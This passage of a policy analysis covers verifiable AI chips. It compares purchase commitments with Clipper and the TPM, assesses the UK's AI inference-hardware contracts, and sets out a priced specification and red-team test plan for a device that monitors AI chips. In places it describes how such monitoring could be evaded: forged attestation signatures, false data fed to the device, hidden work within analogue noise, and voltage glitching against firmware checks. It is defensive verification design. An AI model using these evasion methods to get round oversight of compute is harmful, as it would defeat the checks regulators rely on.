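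Foreign buyers had even less reason to accept a chip whose keys the US government held. The National Research Council considered it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would buy Clipper devices for secure communications. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) warned that American products built to allow wiretapping could lose sales abroad to local products that weren't.

In 1994 Blaze discovered a design flaw that let people use Clipper's encryption while preventing the government from recovering their keys. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls this the final blow. Blaze disagrees, and the sales evidence supports him, because the flaw threatened police access but didn't make calls less private. It's therefore a better explanation for the government losing faith in Clipper than for customers refusing to buy it.

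Jarvis and Martin argue in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the deciding factor was the technology industry's warning that key escrow would limit its growth abroad. They interviewed about a dozen people involved in the debate, some of whom had reputations to defend. They are also explaining why the government eventually abandoned key escrow after trying several versions, not specifically why AT&T sold so few telephones.

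The government had reason to expect this outcome. *1994*, an MIT course page, describes documents showing that the FBI concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if alternatives were outlawed. The government's order gave AT&T a customer, but other customers could still choose encryption without escrow.

The government had done better with DES, which became a federal standard in the 1970s and spread around the world. Anyone could study the algorithm, and IBM licensed its patents free of charge to companies that followed the standard. GOSIP, a set of federal rules for buying computer networks, also used an open standard, but the National Research Council judged that it had largely failed because commercial networks had settled on the internet's protocols instead. A government purchase therefore seems most likely to spread a design that other customers already have some reason to use.

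Usage logs for AI chips would also mainly serve someone other than the owner, but they don't have to be as intrusive as Clipper, because a log of hashes doesn't reveal a customer's conversations the way an escrowed key does. CNAS contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security chip that protects the phone's owner and helps deter theft. This is a good argument that security hardware can be popular, but only weak evidence that cloud companies would welcome a chip that reports on them.

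### How the TPM spread

A TPM stores secret keys, records hashes of the software a computer starts with, and can sign those records for attestation. It began as a separate chip on the motherboard, though many processors now include the same functions. The Trusted Computing Group publishes the specification, and several companies make TPMs. Version 2.0 of the specification is also an international standard.

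The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) required new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers to include TPM version 1.2 or higher where the technology was available. Officials had to justify exceptions in writing. The department set this requirement "in anticipation of emerging encryption product capabilities", so it was buying the chips partly for software it expected to use later.

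This was a purchasing rule, not an advance purchase commitment. It set no quantity or price, and it applied only where manufacturers already offered a TPM. A TPM added only a few dollars to a computer, and PC makers could sell the same models to companies, so the rule was much easier to follow than one requiring a new invention. It may have encouraged manufacturers to include TPMs more widely, but it's hard to say how much, because Microsoft released disk-encryption software the same year that also used the TPM.

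Sales are a poor measure of what the TPM achieved, because the rule required the department to buy TPMs but not to use them. Version 1.2 chips usually arrived switched off, and there seems to be no reliable public count of how many owners activated them. When Microsoft announced in 2021 that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0, many people discovered that their PC already had one, but switched off. The number of TPMs switched on must therefore have been well below the number installed, though this doesn't show how far below.

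Use of the TPM grew when software began to rely on it. Windows now uses the TPM for disk encryption and signing in, and CNAS notes that many video games use it to prevent cheating. A buyer of verifiable AI chips should count the chips that are sending valid reports rather than all the chips that suppliers have delivered.

### Lock-in to a design

Lock-in occurs when an early choice of supplier or design becomes too hard to change. TPM version 1.2 locked its users into RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for hashes, and it allotted each hash exactly the 20 bytes that SHA-1 produces. Researchers had reported weaknesses in SHA-1 by 2005, two years before the Defense Department's rule. In 2017 a team created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

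A verifier recognises software by its hash. If an attacker can prepare a harmless program and a malicious one with the same hash, a verifier that approves the harmless program will also accept the malicious one.

Changing settings couldn't fix version 1.2, because a longer hash wouldn't fit in the chip's records or in its messages to other software. The Trusted Computing Group redesigned the standard for version 2.0, which it published in 2014. Each hash or signature now has a label that identifies its algorithm, so designers can add new algorithms without rewriting everything else. A chip can also keep records with both an old and a new algorithm during a changeover. But a chip already in a computer can't always switch to a new algorithm, because the switch requires new firmware and enough memory to run it.

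On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave buyers a much more urgent reason to insist on replaceable algorithms. While testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, were unaffected. Both had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

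The affected algorithms may include some that chips use to sign attestation reports. An attacker who can break the signature algorithm can forge a chip's reports without touching the chip, so even a perfect tamper-resistant enclosure would not show that the reports are genuine. A device that a funder orders in 2027 might not reach data centers until 2029 and might stay there for five years, so it has to withstand attacks that have not been discovered yet.

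Switching algorithms once may not be enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any production system. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that this is an ideal time for AI to get better at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. His argument holds for algorithms still under review, but it is less reassuring for a chip buyer who has to choose one now.

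Suppose a buyer installs 10,000 security devices at $500 each and thinks there is a 20% chance that their signature algorithm will fail while they are in use. If the algorithm can't be updated, a failure would mean replacing $5 million of devices, so the expected cost is $1 million. To avoid that cost alone, the buyer should be willing to pay up to $100 more per device for an algorithm that a firmware update can replace, provided the update would work. The option to update is worth more than that, because the buyer couldn't trust the devices' reports while waiting for replacements.

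A root of trust usually has permanent code that checks the signature on each firmware update. An attacker who breaks the signature algorithm can sign a malicious update that the device will accept. Because the code is permanent, it needs the strongest protection from the start, perhaps two signatures based on different mathematics. Post-quantum signatures can also be dozens of times longer than older ones, so the device needs spare memory.

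### Lock-in to a supplier

Companies building Clipper devices had to buy the chips from Mykotronx, a California company that programmed them under government arrangements. The White House said it might license other companies later. The algorithm was secret, so no rival could make a compatible chip by studying the standard.

The Defense Department had more choice with the TPM. Its rule named a published standard, so the department could buy from any PC maker that met the standard, and PC makers could choose among several chip suppliers. If one supplier raised its prices or sold a faulty chip, the department could switch to another without changing its rule.

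A published standard would help less with Nvidia's chips, since they run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. With separate devices such as network taps, a data center could replace one company's tap with another's and keep its AI chips.

### Lock-in to a purpose

Clipper was made so that the government could hold a copy of each chip's permanent key, an arrangement called key escrow. Its designers built escrow into the hardware, so when customers rejected it, AT&T couldn't remove it with an update and sell the same chip as an ordinary encryption device.

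The TPM was more adaptable because its basic functions, storing keys and measuring software, were useful for many purposes. Owners who didn't trust it could leave it off, and software companies found new uses for it long after the Defense Department began buying it. But this flexibility also worried early critics, who feared that entertainment companies would eventually use the TPM to control what people could do with music and films they had bought.

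An AI chip buyer faces the same trade-off. CNAS suggests letting exporters update the limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that the policy isn't fixed for an entire generation of hardware. This would help a government keep up with changes in AI development, but a foreign customer might reasonably worry that the exporter would tighten the limit after the sale.

Replacing algorithms creates a similar risk, because the firmware update that replaces a broken signature algorithm could also add a licence check or a remote off switch. The buyer can reduce the risk with a device that accepts new algorithms but has no physical connection that would let it stop the AI chip. That would suit a verifiable chip, but a governable chip must be able to enforce rules, so its owner has to trust whoever can change them. Requiring two organisations to approve each update would make abuse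 harder, but would also slow urgent repairs.

### Does attestation make vendors into gatekeepers?

Patel warns in *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever* that attestation could give a few hardware vendors "permanent gatekeeping power" over AI. If regulators or large customers accept AI services only from certified chips, a company with uncertified chips can't compete for that business, however good its hardware is. The article, a short comment on an online discussion, offers little evidence, but the scenario is plausible.

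A vendor could make a chip less useful without an off switch, by refusing to certify a rival's component or by no longer publishing reference values for an older chip. The chip would still work, but its owner could no longer prove what it was running and might have to replace it to keep regulated customers. An owner who changed the firmware to fix a bug could also fail attestation, even if the change made the chip safer. A government could press the vendor to withhold approval from customers in another country.

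But the vendor doesn't have to decide what passes attestation, because the verifier applies its own policy. The Trusted Computing Group notes that customers can check a vendor's certificates independently, and a verifier can accept chips from several vendors. Cloud companies also increasingly make their own chips. Attestation may even help a small vendor, since it gives customers a reason to trust a company they don't know.

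CNAS argues that well-designed hardware can also protect privacy, but a system can reveal nothing about a customer's work and still exclude the customer.

The TPM's history supports both sides. The chip's manufacturers gained little control over PC owners, because several companies made compatible chips and owners could still run other operating systems. Microsoft gained more, because it could require TPM 2.0 for Windows 11 and leave owners of otherwise usable PCs without official support. The power went to the dominant company that checked the chips, and in AI that could be Nvidia, which already runs the attestation service for its own chips.

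A gatekeeper's power need not be permanent, because a verifier can start accepting another vendor's certificates at any time. But it could last for years if customers build their systems around one vendor's attestation service. A purchase commitment would add to that power if only one vendor's reports qualified for payment. An open commitment would add less, provided the buyer could run its own verifier and accept reports from any chip that met the published specification.

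## The United Kingdom's commitment to buy AI inference chips

On December 6, 2026, the UK government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, for new kinds of AI inference hardware. These contracts are probably the closest precedent for an advance purchase of verifiable AI chips, although the government has not published any requirement that the chips prove where they are or what they run.

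### From the first pledge to the contracts

The UK government first announced the commitment on November 20, 2025, in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. It said it would spend up to £100 million as a "first customer" for start-ups that made good AI hardware but struggled "to get off the ground without investment". The next day, the AI minister told a House of Lords committee that the money would buy chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark (Narayan, 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*). *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025) reported that the government had modelled the commitment on its COVID-19 vaccine purchases. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, accepted that £100 million "sounds small".

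DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on June 8, raised the sum to £150 million and promised a further £250 million purchase of specialised chips. Both belong to a £750 million supercomputer that will combine several types of chip. It will join the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives UK researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a July notice seeking a site for the machine, divides the budget:

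| Part of the supercomputer | Budget | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| New inference hardware from the advance commitment | £150 million | Early 2028 |
| More specialised hardware | £250 million | Between April 2029 and March 2030 |
| Established vendors' hardware, the data center and its infrastructure | £350 million | No separate date |

DSIT planned to award the first £150 million in the summer of 2026, but it awarded the contracts in December, for £3.2 million less than budgeted. Official documents don't explain the difference, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

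### Which terms are public

There seems to be no public tender or award notice for the commitment. DSIT did publish a notice for a separate purchase of cloud computing, DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025). UK law exempts some contracts from the usual notices, so a missing notice doesn't mean that the government broke any rules. But outsiders have to piece the terms together from press releases and plans:

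| Term | What the government has said | What it hasn't published |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Inference hardware for AIRR, including Lumai's Iris servers | Quantities and prices |
| Performance test | The hardware must outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware" | The benchmark, the chip to beat and the date of the comparison |
| Delivery | AIRR's first phase starts in early 2028 | Each supplier's deadline |
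| Payment | In 2025, that it would buy once companies reached a benchmark | Payment dates, and whether any money comes in advance |
| Division of the money | £146.8 million in total | Each company's share |
| Failure | Nothing | Refunds, penalties and cancellation rights |

The performance test comes from *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government's press release for the June plan. It is too vague to serve as a specification, since a chip can beat its rivals on speed but lose on cost. Suppose a start-up promises a chip twice as efficient as the best one on sale in 2026, and the best one doubles its efficiency by early 2028. The start-up's chip would easily beat the 2026 model but only tie with the 2028 one. Comparing against a fixed model gives the supplier a known target, but updating the comparison protects researchers from hardware that is out of date when it arrives. The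 contracts may well define the test more precisely, but companies hoping to win part of the next £250 million can't learn from them.

New chips often arrive late, so the missing terms on failure matter. The government's dispute with Valneva also gives suppliers a reason to care who decides whether they have breached a contract.

### Orders to three named firms

The government defines an AMC as a binding commitment to create a market for a product that is not yet commercially developed, based on technical specifications agreed in advance. This definition is looser than the pneumococcal AMC's design. The UK chose three companies and has announced no top-up or tail price.

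The purchase also lacks an AMC's market test, because AIRR's users pay nothing and might use a Lumai server heavily only because it is free. The contracts are better described as early orders to named firms, like NASA's cargo contracts of 2008 or Frontier's offtakes. Whether they meet the stricter definition of an advance purchase commitment depends on their quantities, prices and standards, which have not been published.

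The 2025 pledge was "subject to due diligence" and wasn't binding for most of its first year, so a company that began designing a chip because of it had no contract to show its investors. By the time the three firms had contracts, early 2028 was little more than a year away, and the government says developing a new chip can take years. The commitment therefore suited companies whose designs were already well advanced and probably did little for those starting from scratch.

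### The case for an early customer

Large customers want to see a new company's chips do real work in a data center before they buy, but the company can't show them this until somebody buys some. DSIT argues that a government can solve this problem by buying first. This gives the supplier revenue and a chance to prove itself at scale, which should then attract investors and larger customers. According to a commentary published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), young AI hardware companies often fail because no customer will take the risk of buying first.

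Ministers also want to keep such companies in Britain. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* reports that SoftBank bought the chip designer Graphcore in 2024 and Qualcomm later bought Alphawave for $2.4 billion. The Council for Science and Technology's *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) raised the further concern that British data centers might fill up with chips from one dominant vendor. The council's six recommendations to the government covered skills, investment and infrastructure, but did not include a purchase commitment.

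One advantage of the purchase over a vaccine subsidy is that the government needed computers for AIRR anyway. If the new chips work about as well for the money as established ones, taxpayers lose very little even if the order made no difference to the suppliers. The main risk is that the chips arrive late or that researchers can't easily run their software on them. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) points out that commercial success will also depend on software, reliability and manufacturing capacity.

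CEPA's commentary supports the plan but warns that the money could be lost on a few failed bets, or that officials could buy slowly or favour politically connected firms. The purchase was slower than planned. Favouritism is harder to judge because the government is also an investor. Its Sovereign AI fund owns stakes in Fractile and OLIX, and the June plan says the fund will help build a pipeline of companies whose hardware could go into AIRR. These stakes let taxpayers share in any success, but they also give the government a financial reason to choose companies it partly owns. There is no evidence that it did so. Publishing the bids' scores would be the simplest way to reassure losing bidders.

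The purchase may also be a poor way to keep companies British. An order brings in revenue, but it doesn't stop the owners from selling the company, and a successful supplier is more attractive to acquirers. Even companies that stay will depend on foreign factories such as TSMC's to make their chips.

### Would the companies have built the chips anyway?

The government first justified the commitment as a way to help start-ups that couldn't get established. Fractile no longer fitted that description when it won its contract. Less than four weeks earlier, on November 11, it had raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The investors included two state bodies, the Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank, and private firms such as CapitalG and Lightspeed.

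| Company | Other funding before the December contract |
|---|---|
| Fractile | A research project backed by ARIA, a state research agency; £165 million in May 2026; more than £500 million in November 2026 |
| OLIX | A nine-figure round in August 2026 that included the Sovereign AI fund |
| Lumai | No large round or Sovereign AI investment mentioned in the award announcement |

If the three companies share the £146.8 million equally, each will receive about £49 million. That is too little to pay for a new chip. The Council for Science and Technology estimated that a leading-edge chip costs $50 million to $100 million to design and about $100 million to manufacture, or roughly £110 million to £150 million in total. Fractile raised more than ten times that £49 million in November, so it could evidently finance its chip without the order.

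The commitment may still have helped Fractile raise money. The government had announced it a year before the November round, and investors may have backed Fractile partly because they expected it to win the order. A public customer could persuade them that the hardware was close to working. But the order was small enough that it can explain only so much of the investment. Even the full £150 million was only 3% of Fractile's valuation, and it was a one-off payment for hardware that would cost money to make. Fractile also had other prospects, and was reportedly in talks with Anthropic by June.

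The award probably had little effect on whether Fractile's chip would exist. It may have brought forward the chip's first large public installation, or persuaded the company to do more of its work in Britain, but the published evidence can't establish either. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) says that the three contracts will create 450 jobs, but this doesn't show the award's effect, because a company with £500 million to spend would be hiring anyway.

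The case for additionality could be much stronger for Lumai, whose servers use light for calculations that other chips do with electronics. A company with an unusual technology and less money has more to gain from a first customer. Lumai welcomed the original pledge as "a significant signal of intent" in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025). But any potential supplier would say that, so the statement is weak evidence that the pledge changed Lumai's plans.

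Investors are already willing to fund promising inference chips, so an order for more computing power has to be very large to make a difference. They have much less reason to fund a tamper-resistant log, so a small order for that could matter more. A funder of verifiable chips should ask applicants what they could build without the contract, and ask again just before signing, because a start-up's finances can change completely within a year.

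### What the purchase asks for on security

The published requirements for the chips don't mention attestation, usage logging or location verification, and the only stated test is performance. These requirements are good evidence of the purchase's purpose, but they don't prove what the suppliers have to build, because the contracts could contain security terms that the government hasn't disclosed.

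DSIT's published security standards apply to the site that will host the supercomputer. The host should hold two general cybersecurity certificates, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus, or have a credible plan to get them by December 2028. DSIT will also consider whether the site can meet a stricter government framework, which covers areas including access control, monitoring and staff training. These rules are sensible for keeping intruders out, but they rely on the operator's honesty. The first chips are due to start running in early 2028, so they could run for most of a year before the host has its certificates.

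The June plan funds hardware security separately, through an £18 million research programme, equal to 4.5% of the £400 million set aside for new chips. One of the programme's main subjects is memory security. Many attacks exploit bugs that let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't be able to reach. CHERI, a technology developed in Britain, attaches limits to each reference to memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to go beyond them.

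This research could help verifiable chips indirectly. A memory bug in a chip's firmware might let an attacker steal the key that signs attestation reports, and CHERI could block many such attacks. But CHERI doesn't record how a chip has been used or protect it against an owner who opens it in a laboratory.

The programme is also at an early stage. DSIT's *Semi-Conductor Study*, a notice with a closing date in May 2026, describes an apparent forerunner, a research platform that was still a concept. The platform would lower the cost of developing secure hardware and help researchers get chips manufactured. In December, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced a Secure Hardware Lab as part of the £18 million programme. The lab will be run by lowRISC, the non-profit company that manages OpenTitan, an open design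 for a root of trust. The lab will have useful expertise, but chip suppliers can win AIRR contracts without working with it.

### Adding verification to the £250 million purchase

The second purchase could connect the two programmes. DSIT has said that government can use procurement to set expectations for security as well as performance, so a verification requirement would fit its stated policy.

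Basic attestation should be the minimum requirement. A start-up could build Caliptra or OpenTitan into its chip, and would probably need attestation anyway to sell to hyperscalers. DSIT could also pay a premium for chips with a working usage log. Making the log compulsory would be riskier, because it might exclude the companies with the best new chips.

DSIT would need to publish its requirement in 2027, before suppliers settle their designs. CNAS estimates that a project would take between 18 months and four years. For hardware that starts operating between April 2029 and March 2030, an 18-month project would have to begin between October 2027 and September 2028, and a four-year project could no longer finish in time.

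Because the chips would come from different companies, each with its own certificates and reference values, DSIT would need a common report format and a verifier that accepted all of them. Running its own verifier would make DSIT less dependent on any one vendor.

Usage logs might be harder to check on this hardware than on ordinary GPUs, because re-running the logged work may not reproduce its output exactly. Lumai calculates with light, and ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes a Fractile project on analogue computing, which represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages. These quantities fluctuate, so two runs of the same computation may give slightly different answers. The inspector would have to allow for small differences, and a dishonest owner could try to hide other work within that allowance. DSIT should measure how large the differences are before it writes a test based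 on re-running.

Britain already has places to do this. The ARIA-supported Scaling Inference Lab compares complete new systems with commercial ones, and one of its first three clusters tests whether different kinds of accelerators can share work (ARIA, 2026). The government has also put £9.8 million into the AIRR Foundry, a supercomputer at Durham University where companies can demonstrate their hardware to customers. Both facilities focus on performance, but they could also measure false attestation failures and the accuracy of operation counts during the same trials. The Secure Hardware Lab or an outside team could try to forge the reports.

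Verification would add £2.5 million to £5 million to a £250 million purchase if it raised the price of the chips by 1% to 2%, the range that *Technical Options* suggests owners might tolerate. The engineering and attack tests would cost extra, and the £18 million programme could pay for some of them. This would be a reasonable use of research money, since small companies may not be able to wait until 2029 to recover the cost.

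Attestation could also benefit AIRR's users by letting them check a machine's software before sending it sensitive data. Companies already use AIRR to develop medical AI from patients' scans. The supercomputer would be a less convincing test of international verification, because its owner would want the checks to succeed. The government could partly make up for this by paying a team to act as a dishonest operator and try to hide a training run from the log.

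If the UK sets requirements for the chips, they should probably not include governability. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* argues that a country that rents its AI from abroad leaves someone else in control of "the off switch". A chip that needed a foreign company's licence to run would create the same problem in a machine the government is building partly to avoid it.

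## A worked commitment for verifiable AI chips

The UK government hasn't published what it will pay per chip or what happens if a supplier fails. A funder buying verifiable chips would have to decide both, and would need a much harder test than one for speed. Suppose the funder offers a premium on each of the first million AI accelerators that pass a security test. The chipmaker sells the chips to its usual customers at the usual price, and the funder pays only for the added security.

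### The break-even premium

The calculation needs five numbers, all of them assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of developing the security feature | $200 million |
| Added cost of making each chip | $200 |
| Chance that the chip passes the test | 50% |
| Chips that earn the premium | 1 million |
| Extra that customers pay for the feature | Nothing |

The $200 million is twice the highest figure that *Technical Options* gives for outside research on a flexHEG, which leaves room for the chipmaker's own engineering. As in the vaccine example, a supplier takes part if its expected margin at least covers its costs. The lowest premium that achieves this is:

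premium = added cost per chip + development cost ÷ (chance of passing × number of chips)

= $200 + $200 million ÷ (0.5 × 1 million) = $600

If the chip passes, the funder pays $600 million. Of this, $200 million covers the added manufacturing cost. The other $400 million is twice the development cost, because the supplier expects to fail half the time. If the chip fails, the funder pays nothing, so its expected payment is $300 million.

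The premium depends heavily on the chance of passing and the number of chips. The total payment if the chip passes is in brackets:

| Chance of passing | 100,000 chips | 250,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $8,200 ($820 million) | $3,400 ($850 million) | $1,000 ($1 billion) |
| 50% | $4,200 ($420 million) | $1,800 ($450 million) | $600 ($600 million) |
| 80% | $2,700 ($270 million) | $1,200 ($300 million) | $450 ($450 million) |

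If the supplier has a 50% chance of success, cutting the order by 90% raises the premium per chip sevenfold but reduces the total by only 30%, because the development cost stays the same. Halving the chance from 50% to 25% adds $400 million to the total at any order size, so the supplier has an incentive to understate its chances. If the funder sets the premium for a 25% chance and the true chance is 80%, it overpays by $550 million on a million chips.

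The supplier also has to wait for its money. If it spends the $200 million three years before it gets paid and could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the $600 premium rises to about $730.

### Why the premium is too small for Nvidia

The $600 million fund equals half a day of Nvidia's data center sales, which average about $1.2 billion a day. It is also about 0.1% of Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers and customers, which total $540 billion according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

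A break-even premium also leaves the supplier no profit on average. If data center sales earn Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%, they bring in roughly $880 million of gross profit a day. To make the security project worth one extra day of gross profit on average, the funder would have to raise the premium to about $2,370 and the fund to $2.4 billion.

The fund wouldn't last long either. Nvidia gave no shipment count or average price for its new Vera Rubin systems (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so estimating its sales volume means assuming a price. At $40,000 per chip, roughly the per-chip price of a $3 million rack of 72, Nvidia sells about 30,000 chips a day. Those sales would use up a million premiums in five weeks.

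Delay is a bigger worry for Nvidia than the size of the premium. Suppose the security feature delays sales by a week, perhaps because a late test reveals a flaw. A week of data center sales is worth about $8.3 billion in revenue and $6.2 billion in gross profit. Nvidia wouldn't lose most of those sales, since many customers would wait and others would buy the previous generation of chips. But if it permanently lost a tenth of them, it would lose about $620 million in gross profit, more than the entire fund.

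The cost depends on where the delay happens. If only shipments are delayed, Nvidia loses little more than a week's interest, or about $12 million at 10% a year. If production stops, the factories may be unable to make up the lost output for years, because they already run at full capacity.

This shortage also weakens any promise to buy, because Nvidia already has more customers than it can serve. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its most advanced manufacturing was about three times supply. A new factory takes two to four years to build. When uncertainty over export rules stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and others had already placed firm orders. Firm orders clearly influence Nvidia, but it already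 gets them without a foundation's help.

CNAS expected supply to stay tight through at least the end of 2026. Blackwood reports that Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, up from $115.8 billion. If demand fell sharply, a guaranteed customer would become more attractive, though $600 million would still be a small order.

Scarcity makes the security feature more expensive. Suppose the designers reserve 1/192 of a chip's computing power for checking the rest, the share that *Technical Options* suggests for double-checking one processing unit. If price is proportional to computing power, a $40,000 chip loses about $208 of its value, slightly more than the $200 assumed for the whole feature.

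A lack of development money doesn't seem to be holding Nvidia back, at least on location checks, which it reportedly told Representative Foster it could implement. Market access is a stronger incentive. The November 2026 export rule gives companies with pending sales to five countries 90 days to obtain licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If those countries account for 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue, a quarter's sales there are worth about $1.1 billion, nearly twice the fund. An exemption for verifiable chips could therefore be worth more to Nvidia than the premium, and it would cost the funder nothing. Customers short of chips are also more likely to accept one that reports its location than to go without.

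### A new entrant and a retrofit maker

The same formula gives very different results for smaller companies. Everything above the break-even row is an assumption:

| | Incumbent | New entrant | Retrofit maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Security feature in a leading chip | Security feature in a new inference chip | Device that monitors eight installed chips |
| Development cost | $200 million | $60 million | $40 million |
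| Added or manufacturing cost per unit | $200 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Chance of passing | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Units | 1 million chips | 50,000 chips | 20,000 devices, for 160,000 chips |
| Break-even payment per unit | $600 | $3,200 | $5,000, or $625 per chip |
| Total if it passes | $600 million | $160 million | $100 million |
| Expected payment | $300 million | $64 million | $50 million |

The entrant's development cost is lower because it can build in an open root of trust such as Caliptra. Its chance of passing is also lower, at 40%, because the chip has a 50% chance of reaching the market and then an 80% chance of passing the test. If the chip sells for $15,000, the premium raises revenue per chip by about a fifth. That might persuade investors, whereas a $600 premium on a $40,000 chip probably wouldn't change Nvidia's plans.

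However, the entrant may have nowhere to make its chips. CNAS reports that customers have booked TSMC's newest manufacturing process through 2028, and that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple. Nvidia is also securing other parts of the supply chain. Under a recent agreement, it expects Kinsus, a Taiwanese company that makes the boards on which chips are mounted, to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times, with completion targeted for the third quarter of 2028. A funder should ask an entrant for proof of a manufacturing slot before counting on its chips, or help pay to reserve one. An older manufacturing process might be easier to book.

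At the assumed price, the entrant's 50,000 chips would also be worth less than two days of Nvidia's sales. They could show that a verifiable chip is practical, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from them about the rest of the world's AI computing.

A retrofit maker avoids the worst of the shortage because its device doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing process. The device can also protect chips that are already running. It costs $5,000 and covers eight chips. That is $625 per chip, about the same as the incumbent's feature, but the funder needs only a sixth as much money to get started. The device adds 1.6% to the price of eight $40,000 chips, within the 1% to 2% that owners might tolerate in ordinary circumstances. *Technical Options* guesses that they might accept 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is strong high-level support.

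Getting the device into a server is harder. *Technical Options* suggests plugging it into one of the slots meant for storage drives, some of which may be empty, and reading the AI chips' memory from there. Nvidia allows other companies' devices to read that memory, but not while confidential computing is switched on. A skilled owner might also feed the device false data through the components between it and the chips. Replacing the network card would give the device a better view of traffic between servers, but the data center's operator would have to agree.

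The funder would need to sign up data centers before ordering the devices, or the devices could end up in storage, as the FBI's Clipper telephones did. Government clusters are the obvious hosts. Private owners would want compensation. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, taking eight offline for a day costs the owner $576.

A retrofit is therefore the best choice for a first commitment, if grants have already produced a convincing prototype. The contract could pay for each protected chip rather than each device, so that an entrant or Nvidia could also earn the payment by building the same functions into its chips.

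### The specification

*Technical Options* lists 25 design goals for a flexHEG. They make a useful checklist, but a contract needs more precise terms, such as a number for "minimal additional cost". The numbers below are proposals for the retrofit device, and no existing standard sets them.

| Term | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Answers location challenges, attests to the attached chips, and logs the amount and hashes of the traffic between servers | A three-month trial on 1,000 chips running known work |
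| Limits on control | Has no way to stop or slow a chip | Inspection of the design and of finished devices |
| Attack resistance | Nobody extracts a key or forges a report | Three independent teams, each with $2 million, six months, 20 devices and the full design |
| Signs of tampering | Inspectors identify at least 80% of opened devices and wrongly flag at most 2% of the others | A blind trial with 200 devices, half of which the attackers have opened and resealed |
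| Performance | AI work slows by at most 0.5% | The same training and inference jobs with and without the device |
| False alarms | At most 1% of honest servers fail a check each month | The three-month trial |
| Privacy | Sends only reports in a published format, up to 1 megabyte a day | Comparison of everything it sends with the permitted format |

The specification leaves out the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues also discuss, because private owners would be much less likely to host a device that included it. The chips would therefore be verifiable but not governable.

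The performance limit is strict because even a small slowdown is expensive. Losing 0.5% of the output of eight $40,000 chips is equivalent to losing $1,600 of hardware, nearly a third of the device's price. A 2% loss would cost more than the device.

The trial must also be large enough to test the false-alarm limit. A thousand chips fill 125 servers, which gives 375 server-months over three months. With that much data, the buyer could show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% per server per month only if there were no false alarms. A stricter limit would need a larger or longer trial.

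A size limit protects large secrets better than small ones. Smuggling out a 1-terabyte model at 1 megabyte a day would take more than 2,700 years, but a customer's password would fit in a single report. The published format should therefore leave no room for arbitrary data, and the owner should receive a copy of every report.

The attack budget is the hardest number to set. An owner who secretly used 10,000 chips would gain computing time worth about $263 million a year at $3 per chip-hour, so a $2 million attack is only a modest test. But the cost of repeating an attack matters as much as the cost of developing it. The 10,000 chips would be housed in 1,250 devices, so an attack that required $50,000 of laboratory work per device would cost $62.5 million to carry out on all of them. If the attackers found a software flaw instead, they might be able to exploit it on every device for almost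 nothing. Each team should report what its attack cost to develop and what it would cost to repeat, and the buyer should reject any device with a flaw that is cheap to exploit again.

Signs of tampering make large-scale cheating riskier still. If an owner opens 5% of the devices at a large site, inspectors who examine 60 devices at random have about a 91% chance of detecting at least one opened device, even if they miss a fifth of the opened ones they examine.

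The funder should choose and pay the testers, because a laboratory that depends on the supplier for business has a reason to be lenient. The funder could also offer a $1 million bonus to any team that breaks the device. The teams should try both known and new methods. One known method is to disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks a firmware signature, which may make it accept unauthorised firmware. Even three good teams wouldn't match the state-level attackers that O'Gara and colleagues have in mind, so the certificate should state the attack budget the device withstood rather than only that it is secure.

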